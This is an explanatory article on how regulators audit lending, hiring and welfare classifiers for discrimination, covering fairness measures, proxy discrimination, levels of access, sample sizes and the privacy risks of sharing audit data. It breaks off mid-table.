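# Regulators' access to classifiers and training data for discrimination audits, and its privacy risks

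## What does auditing a classifier for discrimination involve, and why does it put privacy at risk?

Auditing a classifier for discrimination means checking whether a program that makes decisions about people disadvantages some of them because of their race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. Regulators, hired firms, journalists and companies themselves audit systems that grant credit, screen job applicants, select welfare claims for investigation or rank search results. The auditor compares the decisions that different groups receive, which usually requires a large number of decided cases and a record of each person's group. Collecting or sharing this data puts privacy at risk. For example, a file detailed enough to show whether a lender rejects black applicants too often also shows which applicants are black, what they earn and what they owe.

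### Classifiers, training data and protected attributes

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as approve or refuse. Most classifiers today learn their rules from past records, called training data. A lender, for instance, gathers its loans from the last several years, including each borrower's income, debts, address and whether they repaid. A learning algorithm searches for the rule that best predicts repayment in those records, and the lender then applies the rule to people it has never dealt with. This process can cause harm that nobody intended. In Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation* (2020), the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth argued that biased algorithms tend to result from the standard method itself, because developers pick one objective, usually a stand-in for accuracy or profit, and optimizing for it has side effects nobody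 foresaw.

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. These characteristics vary by country and field. For American lenders, they include race, sex, marital status, religion, age and the receipt of public assistance. In a dataset, the attribute is a column with a handful of possible values, so an audit can only find disparities between groups recorded under different values. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) warn that such columns collapse ethnicity, gender and sexuality into single categories that researchers then treat as self-evident.

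The audit dataset is the set of records on which the auditor tests the classifier. It may be the training data, this year's applications, or records from another source. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, classify auditors by their relationship to the company: internal auditors belong to it, external auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors do neither. Regulators are third-party auditors, which makes them independent but also means that the company has to disclose any record they inspect.

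### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, is treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, as when a lender takes points off women's scores. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, occurs when a rule that looks neutral leaves a protected group worse off without sufficient justification. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) explains both terms this way for lending and identifies disparate treatment by intent. European law makes much the same distinction. Under the EU's racial equality directive, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 2 Concept of discrimination* (2000), direct discrimination is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation, while indirect discrimination occurs when an "apparently neutral provision,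 criterion or practice" puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage.

An auditor needs different information to detect each kind of discrimination. To find direct discrimination, the auditor can check whether the protected attribute is among the classifier's inputs, or change only that attribute in a test case and see whether the output changes. Indirect discrimination is visible only when the auditor counts outcomes for each group.

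The legal standing of disparate impact in American lending is in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises lenders, removed it from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Fair Lending Model* that this leaves open whether the Act itself forbids disparate impact, and that courts have consistently found that it does. In October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

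### A lender with 10,000 applicants

The parity gap is the rate of favourable decisions in one group minus the rate in the other. If a lender's classifier approves 5,400 of 9,000 majority-group applicants (60%) and 500 of 1,000 minority-group applicants (50%), the gap is 10 percentage points. A gap of zero is called demographic parity. Some auditors divide the rates instead, which here gives 50/60, or about 0.83. That is slightly above the 0.8 threshold used in an American rule of thumb, under which a lower ratio signals a problem.

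Is a ten-point gap discrimination? The number can't settle that, because the groups may differ in how many of their members would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, press two objections against demographic parity. A lender could achieve it by choosing creditworthy people from the majority and careless picks from the minority, so long as the percentages match. And a perfect classifier, one that approved exactly the people who would repay, would fail the test whenever repayment rates differ. Their alternative is equalized odds, which compares people with the same outcome. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for approval, $Y=1$ for repayment and $A$ for the group. Equalized odds requires

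$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

Under equalized odds, applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and applicants who would default also have the same chance in both groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for those who would repay.

Suppose 6,000 of the majority and 500 of the minority would repay. The table shows two ways the lender could arrive at its 60% and 50%.

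| | Majority | Minority, case A | Minority, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved among those who would repay | 4,800 of 6,000 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Approved among those who would default | 600 of 3,000 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Approved in total | 5,400 of 9,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

In case A the classifier satisfies equalized odds, and the whole gap reflects the difference in repayment. In case B the parity gap is the same, but the classifier has higher error rates for the minority. It refuses 150 creditworthy minority applicants, whereas it would refuse 100 at the majority's error rate. A table that counts correct and incorrect decisions in this way is called a confusion matrix, and an auditor needs one for each group.

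Filling it in is harder than the example suggests, because the lender will never learn whether the 4,100 people it turned away would have repaid. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) treats this as a general problem, since the outcome is often known only after a favourable decision. Equalized odds also doesn't account for why borrowers defaulted. If the lender used to charge the minority higher interest, it partly caused some of the defaults.

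Regulators may also ask whether applicants with similar finances get similar decisions. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) calls this conditional statistical parity and notes that the result depends on which characteristics the auditor holds constant. An auditor who compares only applicants from the same postcode will miss a gap between groups that arises from the use of postcodes.

The parity gap and equalized odds require little personal data. The parity gap uses each applicant's decision and group, and equalized odds also uses the outcome. If each of these has two possible values, the 10,000 files reduce to eight counts, and an auditor could compute both measures without names, incomes or addresses. But the counts don't show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues prove that quite different causes, which people might judge very differently, can produce identical statistics.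 To find the cause, an auditor has to look at the inputs, which are far more revealing. Both kinds of audit require data on applicants' groups.

### Why deleting race does not settle the matter

Hardt and colleagues reject fairness through unawareness, the idea of preventing discrimination by keeping an attribute such as race out of the classifier, because other inputs can predict the missing attribute. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank that never looks at race but approves home loans by zip code, in a city where two zip codes are mostly white and two mostly black. The effect is close to that of using race outright. In a variant of the example, the bank also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline it. This evens out offers across the races, although the bank is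 still sorting people by a stand-in for race. A classifier can therefore discriminate even when its parity gap is zero, and how much of its inner workings an auditor must see to detect this depends on the case.

Real inputs are usually subtler. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes a lender, Earnest, whose model used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The office alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white ones to be penalised in approvals and loan terms, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, measured a similar effect on 20,000 applications to a lender in Southern Europe. A simple statistical model without any sensitive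 attributes approved a marginalised group at 0.67 times the rate of others. With a more accurate neural network, the ratio was 0.58. This evidence comes from one lender, but it suggests that better prediction may not fix the problem.

A little algebra shows how the stand-in takes over. Suppose that loan officers used to set credit limits $y$ according to income $x$, and also cut the limits of minority applicants:

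$$y = b_0 + b_1 x + \beta s + e,$$

where $s$ is 1 for the minority and 0 for everyone else, $\beta$ is negative and $e$ is random noise. A developer deletes $s$ and fits a line to income alone. With enough data, the slope of that line comes out as

$$b_1 + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

If the minority earns less on average, the covariance is negative and the second term is positive. The model then gives income more weight than the loan officers did, because a low income partly indicates minority membership, so the slope on income still reflects the officers' discrimination. The second term is zero only if the officers did not discriminate or if income and group are uncorrelated. To remove it, the developer needs $s$ when fitting the model, though not when applying the finished rule.

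Auditors, like developers, lack data on people's protected traits, and the law makes that data hard to get. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, written for bank examiners, states that American lenders may not ask applicants for their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions that include self-tests and monitoring. This fair-lending rule aims to keep the information from whoever makes the decision. In Europe the obstacle is data protection law. Legal scholars Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in IAPP's *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* that a firm checking its system for ethnic bias may not know anyone's ethnicity, and that the General Data Protection Regulation in principle bans the use of such data.

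American lenders commonly get around this gap by estimating applicants' race. Black and colleagues, who interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, describe the use of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which bases the estimate on surname and address. Applicants don't have to be asked their race, but the estimate creates a new record of it, which may be wrong and which they have no chance to refuse.

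### Three directions in which an audit can leak

An audit can leak information about individuals to the regulator, the company or outsiders, and who is at risk depends on which of them receives it.

If the lender gives the regulator its audit dataset, officials can read the finances of 10,000 loan applicants who had no say in the inspection. If the regulator also asks for the training data, officials can read the records of earlier borrowers too. Those borrowers may be at some risk even if the regulator only sends test cases to the classifier, since a classifier can respond a little differently to records it learned from. Kearns and Roth point out in the Brookings essay that financial regulators already hold extremely sensitive trading data and are not allowed to use it for other purposes. Such a restriction keeps honest officials from misusing the data but does less to prevent carelessness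 or theft.

Leakage to the company is easier to overlook, because the company already has the applications. But it lacks the protected attribute, and the people at risk are those whose attribute someone supplied for the test. A bank lawyer told Black and colleagues about a tool that lets the bank's developers estimate a model's bias without seeing anyone's race. The bank limits the number of runs because a developer who repeatedly adjusted the model and reran the tool, 150 times in the lawyer's example, could infer the demographic information from the results. A lender that learned its applicants' race this way could use it to discriminate directly. The lender can also receive whole records. If a regulator submits its own audit dataset to the lender's classifier, the lender gets details of people who may never have been its customers.

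Outsiders can learn about the people in audit data through a breach or through published results. A breach exposes everyone in the stolen file, and deleting the names first is weak protection. The Brookings essay recounts how, in the mid-1990s, Latanya Sweeney matched supposedly anonymous Massachusetts medical records with the public voter roll and identified the governor's record. Published statistics can also reveal information about individuals when groups are small. If an audit report states that the lender refused every minority applicant over 70 in some town, anyone who knows such an applicant also knows the decision. The risk grows as audits examine narrower groups. Kearns and Roth describe methods that check error rates for groups as narrow as disabled Hispanic women over 55, and the lender's 1,000 minority applicants might include two or three of them. Differential privacy, which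 adds random noise to the published figures, is the best-known defence.

### Personal privacy and trade secrets

Companies also have secrets to protect in an audit, chiefly the classifier and the know-how behind it. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) observes that trade secrets, intellectual property rights and terms of service make it harder for regulators, journalists and researchers to investigate such systems. Companies have some reason for concern, since some auditing methods, according to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), send a classifier so many queries that the auditor could rebuild it.

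A company's interest in keeping its model secret is different from the applicants' interest in privacy. If the lender published a handwritten scoring formula, it would lose its secret without exposing any applicant. The applicants would lose some privacy if the lender gave a regulator all 10,000 files under a strict confidentiality agreement, even though the formula would stay secret. Cen and Alur list proprietary information separately from security and privacy among the interests that limit an auditor's access. The two interests overlap somewhat for learned classifiers, because the model that the company wants to keep secret may contain information about the people in its training data. But a company that cites its customers' privacy when it refuses a regulator access may be protecting its model, so it's worth asking which interest a given restriction serves.

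### Where the question came from

During the 2010s lawmakers wanted automated decisions to be free of discrimination, and they also wanted firms to collect as little personal data as possible. These aims conflict, and by 2016 the regression argument above had appeared in the legal literature as a reason to let developers use sensitive data under safeguards. That debate was mostly about what companies may do with the data.

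Kearns and Roth's essay shifted attention to regulators. They complained that academics and journalists were doing most of the auditing, one system at a time and often in breach of the companies' terms of service, while American regulators acted only after harm had been done. They proposed giving the appropriate regulators, and no one else, ongoing automated access for permitted purposes only. They argued that regulators could check whether error rates were equal across groups without seeing the program's code, by sending it cases and computing a few averages. Their example was Apple's new credit card, which customers had accused of giving women lower credit limits.

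The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated that card using a more traditional method. It obtained the bank's underwriting data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and used regression analysis to look for disparate impact. In March 2021 it reported that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no violation of fair-lending law. To reach that finding, it had to collect credit data on all these applicants, whether or not they had ever complained. Researchers still disagree about how much of this data an audit requires. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) cites proposals for audits that reveal neither the data nor the model.

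## How much access does a regulator need to detect discrimination?

How much access a regulator needs depends on what it is trying to prove. Counts of decisions by group can reveal a gap but not its cause. A regulator may need individual records, the classifier or its training data to explain the gap or to show that the company could have avoided it.

### Tables of outcomes by group

A table of counts exposes individuals least, and a Dutch case shows how far it can support a legal argument. The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents an allowance towards childcare, pursued suspected fraud so harshly that a parliamentary inquiry in 2020 found an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned. Several dozen parents complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that the authority had also discriminated against them. The Institute investigated whether the anti-fraud measures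 had affected people of foreign descent more than others.

Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, described the method. For each measure, the Institute counted the parents who had and had not suffered the bad outcome, separately for those of foreign and Dutch descent. From these four counts it computed an odds ratio, which is the odds of the bad outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. For the risk model that picked applications for manual checks, the ratio was 8.39 in 2014 and 5.74 in 2018. For the lender with 10,000 applicants, the odds ratio for refusal would be (500/500) ÷ (3,600/5,400) = 1.5.

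To judge whether a disparity was significant, the Institute imagined a population split evenly between the two groups. At an odds ratio of 3.52, about 78 of every 100 people selected would be of foreign descent (3.52/4.52 ≈ 0.78). The Institute counted a shift of more than 25 percentage points from an even split as significant, and all but one of the measures exceeded that threshold. The lender, at 60 to 40, would not. The conversion from odds ratio to share is accurate only when selection is rare, and an odds ratio generally overstates the difference between two rates. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that, across all supervisory action, the authority was on average up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent.

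The tables mattered because they shifted the burden of proof. The Institute's 2022 report, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*, explains that European case law lets a finding about groups create a presumption of discrimination in individual complaints. The tax authority then has to prove that it did not break equal treatment law. More generally, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the legal presumption determines who has to provide the evidence. Where counts are enough to reverse the presumption, the regulator can leave the explanation to the organisation that already holds the files.

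Producing the tables took much more than counts, though. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes the case as an audit from confusion matrices alone, comparing men and women. But according to the Institute's report, its staff worked on the tax authority's premises, on the authority's laptops, with records of everyone who received the allowance in 2014 and 2018, and they compared parents by descent. The tables were not confusion matrices either, because they didn't show which parents had actually broken the rules. The authority had never systematically recorded whom it accused of intent or gross negligence, so someone had to search officials' notes on each case by hand to produce the figures for that measure. The first and second sets of data each took about five months to arrive.

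A regulator that asked only for the finished tables would have had to accept the authority's choices, including how it defined descent and a bad outcome. The regulator also could not have regrouped the parents or compared those with similar incomes and family sizes. Aggregate tables work best when the regulator, or someone it trusts, can build them from the records.

### Individual records with decisions

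An auditor who has data with one row per person can check the counts, regroup people and hold legitimate characteristics constant. The best-known audit of this kind is ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. According to Zaccour and colleagues, ProPublica obtained individual records, including the program's scores, through a public records request. It matched them with what the defendants later did, compared true and false positive rates by race, and found disparities.

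The company behind COMPAS and several academics disputed ProPublica's method. One later criticism was that the dataset may have lacked some of the inputs that COMPAS used. Zaccour and colleagues blame such disputes largely on poor access, which seems partly right. Better records would have shown what information the program had about each defendant, but people with the same complete dataset can still disagree about which error rates ought to be equal.

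Records show real decisions about real applicants, including whatever staff did after the classifier produced its score. But an auditor can't learn from them how the classifier would treat a kind of applicant who has not yet applied, and by the time there are enough records to detect discrimination, the classifier has already affected the people in them.

Missing data on race and sex further reduces the number of records an auditor can use. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, normally on historical data. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules forbid auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex. Applicants who did not state theirs are therefore left out of the analysis, and even a large dataset can end up with too few records for a statistically significant result. In that case the rules allow test data, including invented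 applicants, but an auditor can use invented applicants only by running them through the tool.

### Query access

An auditor with query access can choose which cases to run through a classifier. It can test the classifier before launch, try unusual combinations of characteristics, or submit the same application twice with only the race changed. Cen and Alur compare this kind of testing to crash-testing a car without taking the engine apart.

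The paired test for direct discrimination can pass a classifier that an auditor should not pass. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias*, give an example with six equally educated employees, three white and three black. Two of the white employees and one of the black employees live in suburb A, and the others live in suburb B. The classifier predicts a high salary for anyone in A and a low one for anyone in B. Changing an employee's race never changes the prediction, so the classifier passes the paired test. Yet it predicts high salaries for two thirds of the white employees and one third of the black ones. Xu and colleagues propose that the auditor hold constant only the characteristics that the regulator accepts as proper causes of the outcome, which here include education but not suburb. Choosing those characteristics is more a policy decision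 than a statistical one.

The example also shows that queries alone are not enough. To notice the problem, the auditor has to know that more of the white employees live in suburb A. In general, a parity gap depends on both the classifier and the people it classifies, so an auditor with query access still needs an audit dataset that resembles the real applicants. Sometimes the auditor can assemble one from other sources. In a 2016 audit of PredPol, a predictive policing program, Kristian Lum and William Isaac queried the model with de-identified police records and a synthetic population.

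Systems that rank people are harder to audit because each person's outcome depends on other people's scores. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, described a model that the city of Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients for fraud risk between 2017 and 2021. Each recipient got a score between 0 and 1, and officials referred the top 10 percent for investigation. An auditor who submitted an invented recipient and received a score of 0.6 could not tell from that score alone whether the person would be referred.

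### Training data

Training data can show an auditor where a bias may have come from. The lender's old loans might include very few minority borrowers, or record the lower credit limits that loan officers once gave them. But training data is poor evidence of what the finished classifier does. Cen and Alur stress that the same data can produce many models, depending on the learning algorithm and its settings, and that these may differ in fairness as well as accuracy. For example, one of Alcarva's two models of the same loan applications was harder on the marginalised group than the other. Cen and Alur therefore doubt that strict rules about the content of training data would achieve much, since a developer could follow them and still end up with a harmful model.

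Regulators have a better reason to ask for training data when they already know about a gap between groups and the company says it was unavoidable. With the data, they can fit other models and check whether any of them predicts repayment about as well with a smaller gap. They can't make that comparison with queries to the classifier or tables of outcomes.

### Internals and documentation

The last level covers the model's inner workings and information about its development and use. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define white-box access as full access to the model, including its learned numerical weights. They define outside-the-box access as access to information about how the company built and uses the model, such as source code, documentation, data and internal test results. They also describe several levels of grey-box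 access, between black-box and white-box, in which the auditor sees some internal signals, such as the probability behind a decision.

A list of inputs alone can be strong evidence of direct discrimination. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, including gender, language skills, neighbourhood and case workers' subjective assessments. In the childcare case, Equinet notes, earlier official investigations had found that one of the tax authority's self-learning algorithms treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Those investigations showed how the system worked, and the Institute's tables later showed how heavily the authority's practices had affected people of foreign descent. Neither the investigators nor the Institute could have reached their conclusions from the other's evidence alone.

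Documentation about training can also reveal choices that nobody would guess from the outputs. Cen and Alur cite Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when it ranked posts. Posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. The company did not detect this until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

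A French audit shows what an outsider can learn from a model's design alone. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net examined the algorithm that France's family benefits fund uses to look for fraud. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the group knew the model's objective function but had no labelled dataset and could not query the system. It built a replica and ran simulated claimants through it, each representing a typical profile, so the method exposed no real claimant's record. If the replica is faithful, this method can show that one profile scores higher than another, but not how many real claimants fit each profile or how many the fund investigated. Unlike the Dutch Institute, La Quadrature therefore could not measure what had happened to real claimants.

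### Is query access the minimum, or too little?

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always get at least query access. Their main reason is that queries show the behaviour of the classifier the company actually uses, while the same data or design might have produced many others. Queries also reveal little about the company's technology. The same test is easy to repeat, and it works for different companies and after a model is redesigned. They add that hiring managers can misreport their preferences when they know about a test, while a program will respond to an auditor as it does in practice. This last point holds only if the company connects the auditor to the same classifier that its customers face.

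Casper and colleagues consider query access far too weak. A classifier has so many possible inputs that auditors can try only a tiny fraction, and their choice of test cases can bias the result. Auditors also can't examine the parts of a system separately. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the bias. When auditors rely on queries alone to explain a system's decisions, they often misidentify the reasons.

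These objections are less serious for a discrimination audit. Much of the paper is about chatbots and other generative systems, where auditors look for rare failures such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards. A parity gap is an average over applicants, and the number of queries needed to estimate an average does not grow with the number of possible inputs. If the audit dataset resembles the real applicants, an auditor can measure the gap of a huge neural network as precisely as that of a ten-line formula. White-box access would not improve the measurement much or supply the missing information about who applies.

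The objections are stronger when the auditor asks about causes or very small groups. The bank that artificially evened out its loan offers had no parity gap, so an auditor would need to know how it chose its targets. The point about separate parts also matters, because a lender may combine a credit score with a minimum income rule and a manual review. New York's rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the hiring tool alone or the whole process around it.

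The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that much of American law considers intent. They object mainly to routinely giving regulators access to the whole development process. For classifiers like those lenders use, the most useful additions to query access are probably a representative audit dataset and good documentation. The documentation would cover the cut-off, the steps before and after the classifier, and the list of inputs, which reveals nothing about individual applicants.

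### Checking the model before or after deployment

Regulators also have to decide when to check for discrimination. They can wait for results and penalise bad ones, or inspect the algorithm after training but before the company uses it. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) compares these options in a model of a regulator and a lender.

The lender chooses either a risky lending rule, which extends credit to many people, or a conservative one. The economy then turns out good or bad. The payoffs are as follows.

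| | Lender's profit, good economy | Lender's profit, bad economy | Regulator's benefit, good economy | Regulator's benefit, bad economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky rule | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Conservative rule | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The lender prefers the risky rule whether the economy is good or bad, while the regulator prefers it only in a good economy. Before choosing, the lender sees training data that help predict the economy. With probability 3/4 the data are promising, and the economy then has a 2/3 chance of being good. With probability 1/4 the data show that a downturn is certain.

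Suppose the regulator looks only at results and imposes a penalty that cuts the lender's profit to −6 whenever the lender uses the risky rule and the economy is bad. Even when the data look promising, the risky rule now earns the lender an average of (2/3)(6) + (1/3)(−6) = 2, while the conservative rule earns (2/3)(4) + (1/3)(1) = 3. The lender therefore always uses the conservative rule and rejects people whom both it and the regulator would have liked it to accept. If the regulator instead inspects the training phase, at a cost of $c$, it can allow the risky rule when the data look promising and forbid it otherwise.

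| Type of oversight | Lender's choice | Regulator's average benefit | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Penalty for bad results | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection before deployment | Risky only if the data look promising | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad result | Risky only if the data look promising | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

Inspection before deployment beats the alternatives in the first two rows if it costs less than 0.75. The last option is cheaper because the regulator inspects the file only when the risky rule has coincided with a bad economy, which happens a quarter of the time. The threat of inspection keeps the lender honest in the other cases. But under this option, harm has already occurred by the time the regulator inspects.

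Penalties for bad results do poorly in this example partly because of its particular numbers. Gillis and colleagues point out that a milder penalty, which reduces the lender's profit to 0, would make the lender choose correctly. But a regulator would need to know a good deal about the lender's profits to set the penalty that precisely, and the milder penalty might not deter the lender if a good economy could sometimes follow bad data.

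The example is about financial risk, but the same problem arises with discrimination, because a parity gap can widen when different people apply. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, warn that a company judged only on its realised gap may turn away qualified people from one group in case the other group's applicants turn out to be weaker. They also show that a regulator that can't understand a whole model should ask for a summary aimed at the suspected problem, such as what drives racial disparities. A general summary of what drives the average prediction may leave out the part that the company has distorted.

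Gillis and colleagues treat $c$ as the regulator's own cost, but it could also include past borrowers' loss of privacy, since inspecting the training phase may require their records. Counting that loss strengthens the case for inspecting only after a warning sign. A regulator could monitor outcomes through tables and ask for training data only when the tables show signs of discrimination, so most borrowers' records would never leave the lender.

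### How many people an audit has to include

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the lender's parity gap from a sample. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the approval rates in the two groups and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people sampled from each, the 95% margin of error on the gap is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

A random sample of 1,000 applicants contains about 900 from the majority and 100 from the minority. With approval rates of 60% and 50%, the margin is

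$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{900}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}\approx 0.103,$$

or about ±10 percentage points. The true gap is 10 points, so the regulator would have slightly less than an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 minority applicants. Adding majority applicants hardly helps: with all 9,000 of them in the sample and still only 100 from the minority, the margin would remain just under 10 points.

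If the regulator instead takes 500 people from each group, the total is still 1,000, but the margin falls to about ±6 points and the chance of detecting the gap rises to almost 90%. However, this design reduces privacy in two ways. Someone must first sort all 10,000 applicants by group, and the sample then includes half of the minority applicants but only one in 18 of the majority. Minority applicants, whom the audit is meant to protect, are therefore nine times as likely as majority applicants to have an official read their file.

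Precision is expensive because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample. To halve it, a regulator needs four times as many people. A margin of ±3 points would take about 2,100 people from each group, and the lender had only 1,000 minority applicants all year. Even with every file, the margin would be about ±3.3 points if the regulator wants to draw conclusions about how the classifier will treat future applicants. (If it cares only about this year's decisions, the margins are somewhat smaller, and they vanish once it has all the files.)

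Other measures of fairness need still more data. Equal opportunity concerns only people who would repay, and a random sample of 1,000 would include about 50 such people from the minority. In case B of the earlier example, the margin of error on the 10-point difference between creditworthy applicants in the two groups would be about ±13 points, so the regulator would probably miss the difference.

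Discrimination against intersections of groups is even harder to detect. If minority women over 60 make up 1% of applicants, a random sample of 1,000 includes about ten of them, and the margin of error on their approval gap exceeds 30 percentage points. Including all 100 who apply in a year would reduce it to about 10 points. To find 500 in a random sample, the regulator would need 50,000 applications, or five years of this lender's business. Testing many small groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 groups that the classifier treats equally, on average one will appear to suffer discrimination at the 95% level by chance. Small samples can even make the wrong group appear to be the victim, as happened in some of the audits that Zaccour and colleagues simulated.

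A regulator that checks for discrimination against groups defined by a combination of protected attributes will tend to ask for every record over several years, with several of those attributes attached, and this is also the dataset whose leak would do the most damage.

### Cutting the number of queries

An auditor with query access can sometimes manage with far fewer answers if it chooses its queries well. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above some credit score, and has the scores and groups of all 10,000 applicants. It sorts them by score and queries the classifier on the person in the middle. If the classifier approves that person, it also approves everyone with a higher score, so one answer reveals the decisions for half the list. By repeating this on the remaining half, the auditor can find the cut-off within 14 queries and calculate the parity gap exactly.

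Yan and Zhang's method of active fairness auditing, published in 2022, applied this idea to a broader class of classifiers. As *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (September 2026) describes it, the auditor starts with all the classifiers that the company might be using and asks only about people whom the remaining classifiers would classify differently. Each answer rules out some classifiers. The auditor can stop when all those left have the same parity gap on its audit dataset, even if they still differ in other ways. The algorithm works only on linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off. It is also one of the methods that can leave the auditor with a working copy of the model.

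The 2026 paper's method, ALeBi, is meant to avoid this by changing what the company reveals. The auditor submits one person from each group at the same time and receives only the difference between the two decisions. With two groups, the answer is +1 if the classifier approves the first person and refuses the second, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average answer equals the parity gap however the auditor pairs people, as long as each person is drawn fairly from their own group. With the lender's approval rates and random pairs, 30% of the answers would be +1 and 20% would be −1, which gives the correct gap of 10 points.

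ALeBi saves queries by learning the pattern of these differences and asking only about pairs whose answer it can't yet predict. Let $\eta$ be the error that the auditor will tolerate and $\delta$ the chance of exceeding it. Simple sampling from $k$ groups takes on the order of $(k/\eta^2)\log(1/\delta)$ queries. The corresponding upper bound for ALeBi, when $s$ is smaller than $n$, is on the order of

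$$s\log\frac{e\,n}{s}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}, \qquad\text{where } n\approx\frac{D+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta}.$$

$D$ measures how varied the company's possible classifiers are, and $s$ measures how many pairs might each need a separate query because some candidate classifier differs from a reference classifier on that pair alone. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of queries that simple sampling needs, but adds only a fixed number for ALeBi. This benefit disappears if $s$ is unlimited, and the paper proves that any auditor using such paired queries needs at least roughly the smaller of $s$ and $1/(2\eta)$ of them.

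In experiments on COMPAS, German credit and student data, ALeBi's error after 1,000 queries was generally much smaller than that of simple sampling or of reconstructing the model, though reconstruction did as well or better when it identified the model exactly. On COMPAS, with two groups and a linear classifier, ALeBi's error was 0.00002, against 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method. The difference is too small to matter to a regulator, since both errors are under a hundredth of a percentage point. These errors are also relative to the audit dataset. If that dataset has only 100 minority applicants, estimates of how the classifier treats applicants in general still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

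The gain in confidentiality is only partial. When the classifier returns plain approvals and refusals, an answer of +1 or −1 reveals both people's decisions, and only 0 leaves them uncertain. For the lender, the answers for half of all random pairs would reveal both decisions. The auditor also still needs everyone's inputs and group to choose the pairs.

An auditor can also save queries by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an auditor who draws people at random and updates a score after each answer from the classifier. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between how well the answers fit a gap above the legal tolerance and how well they fit a gap within it. The auditor reports a violation if the score reaches 2.77, reports compliance if it falls to −1.56, and otherwise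 continues until the queries run out. In the classical theory of such tests, these limits correspond to a 5% chance of a false accusation and a 20% chance of missing a violation. That theory compares two exact values, but this test compares two ranges of possible gaps, so the paper doesn't present those error rates as guarantees.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried the method on neural networks that use American census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. They compared men with women, set the tolerance at 5 points and allowed up to 4,000 queries. The table gives averages over 20 runs for one type of network. The raw score is the number the network computes and then converts into a probability and a decision.

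| Data and measure | True gap (points) | Queries, decisions only | Queries, raw scores | Correct verdicts, stopping early (decisions only) | Correct verdicts, full sample (decisions only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
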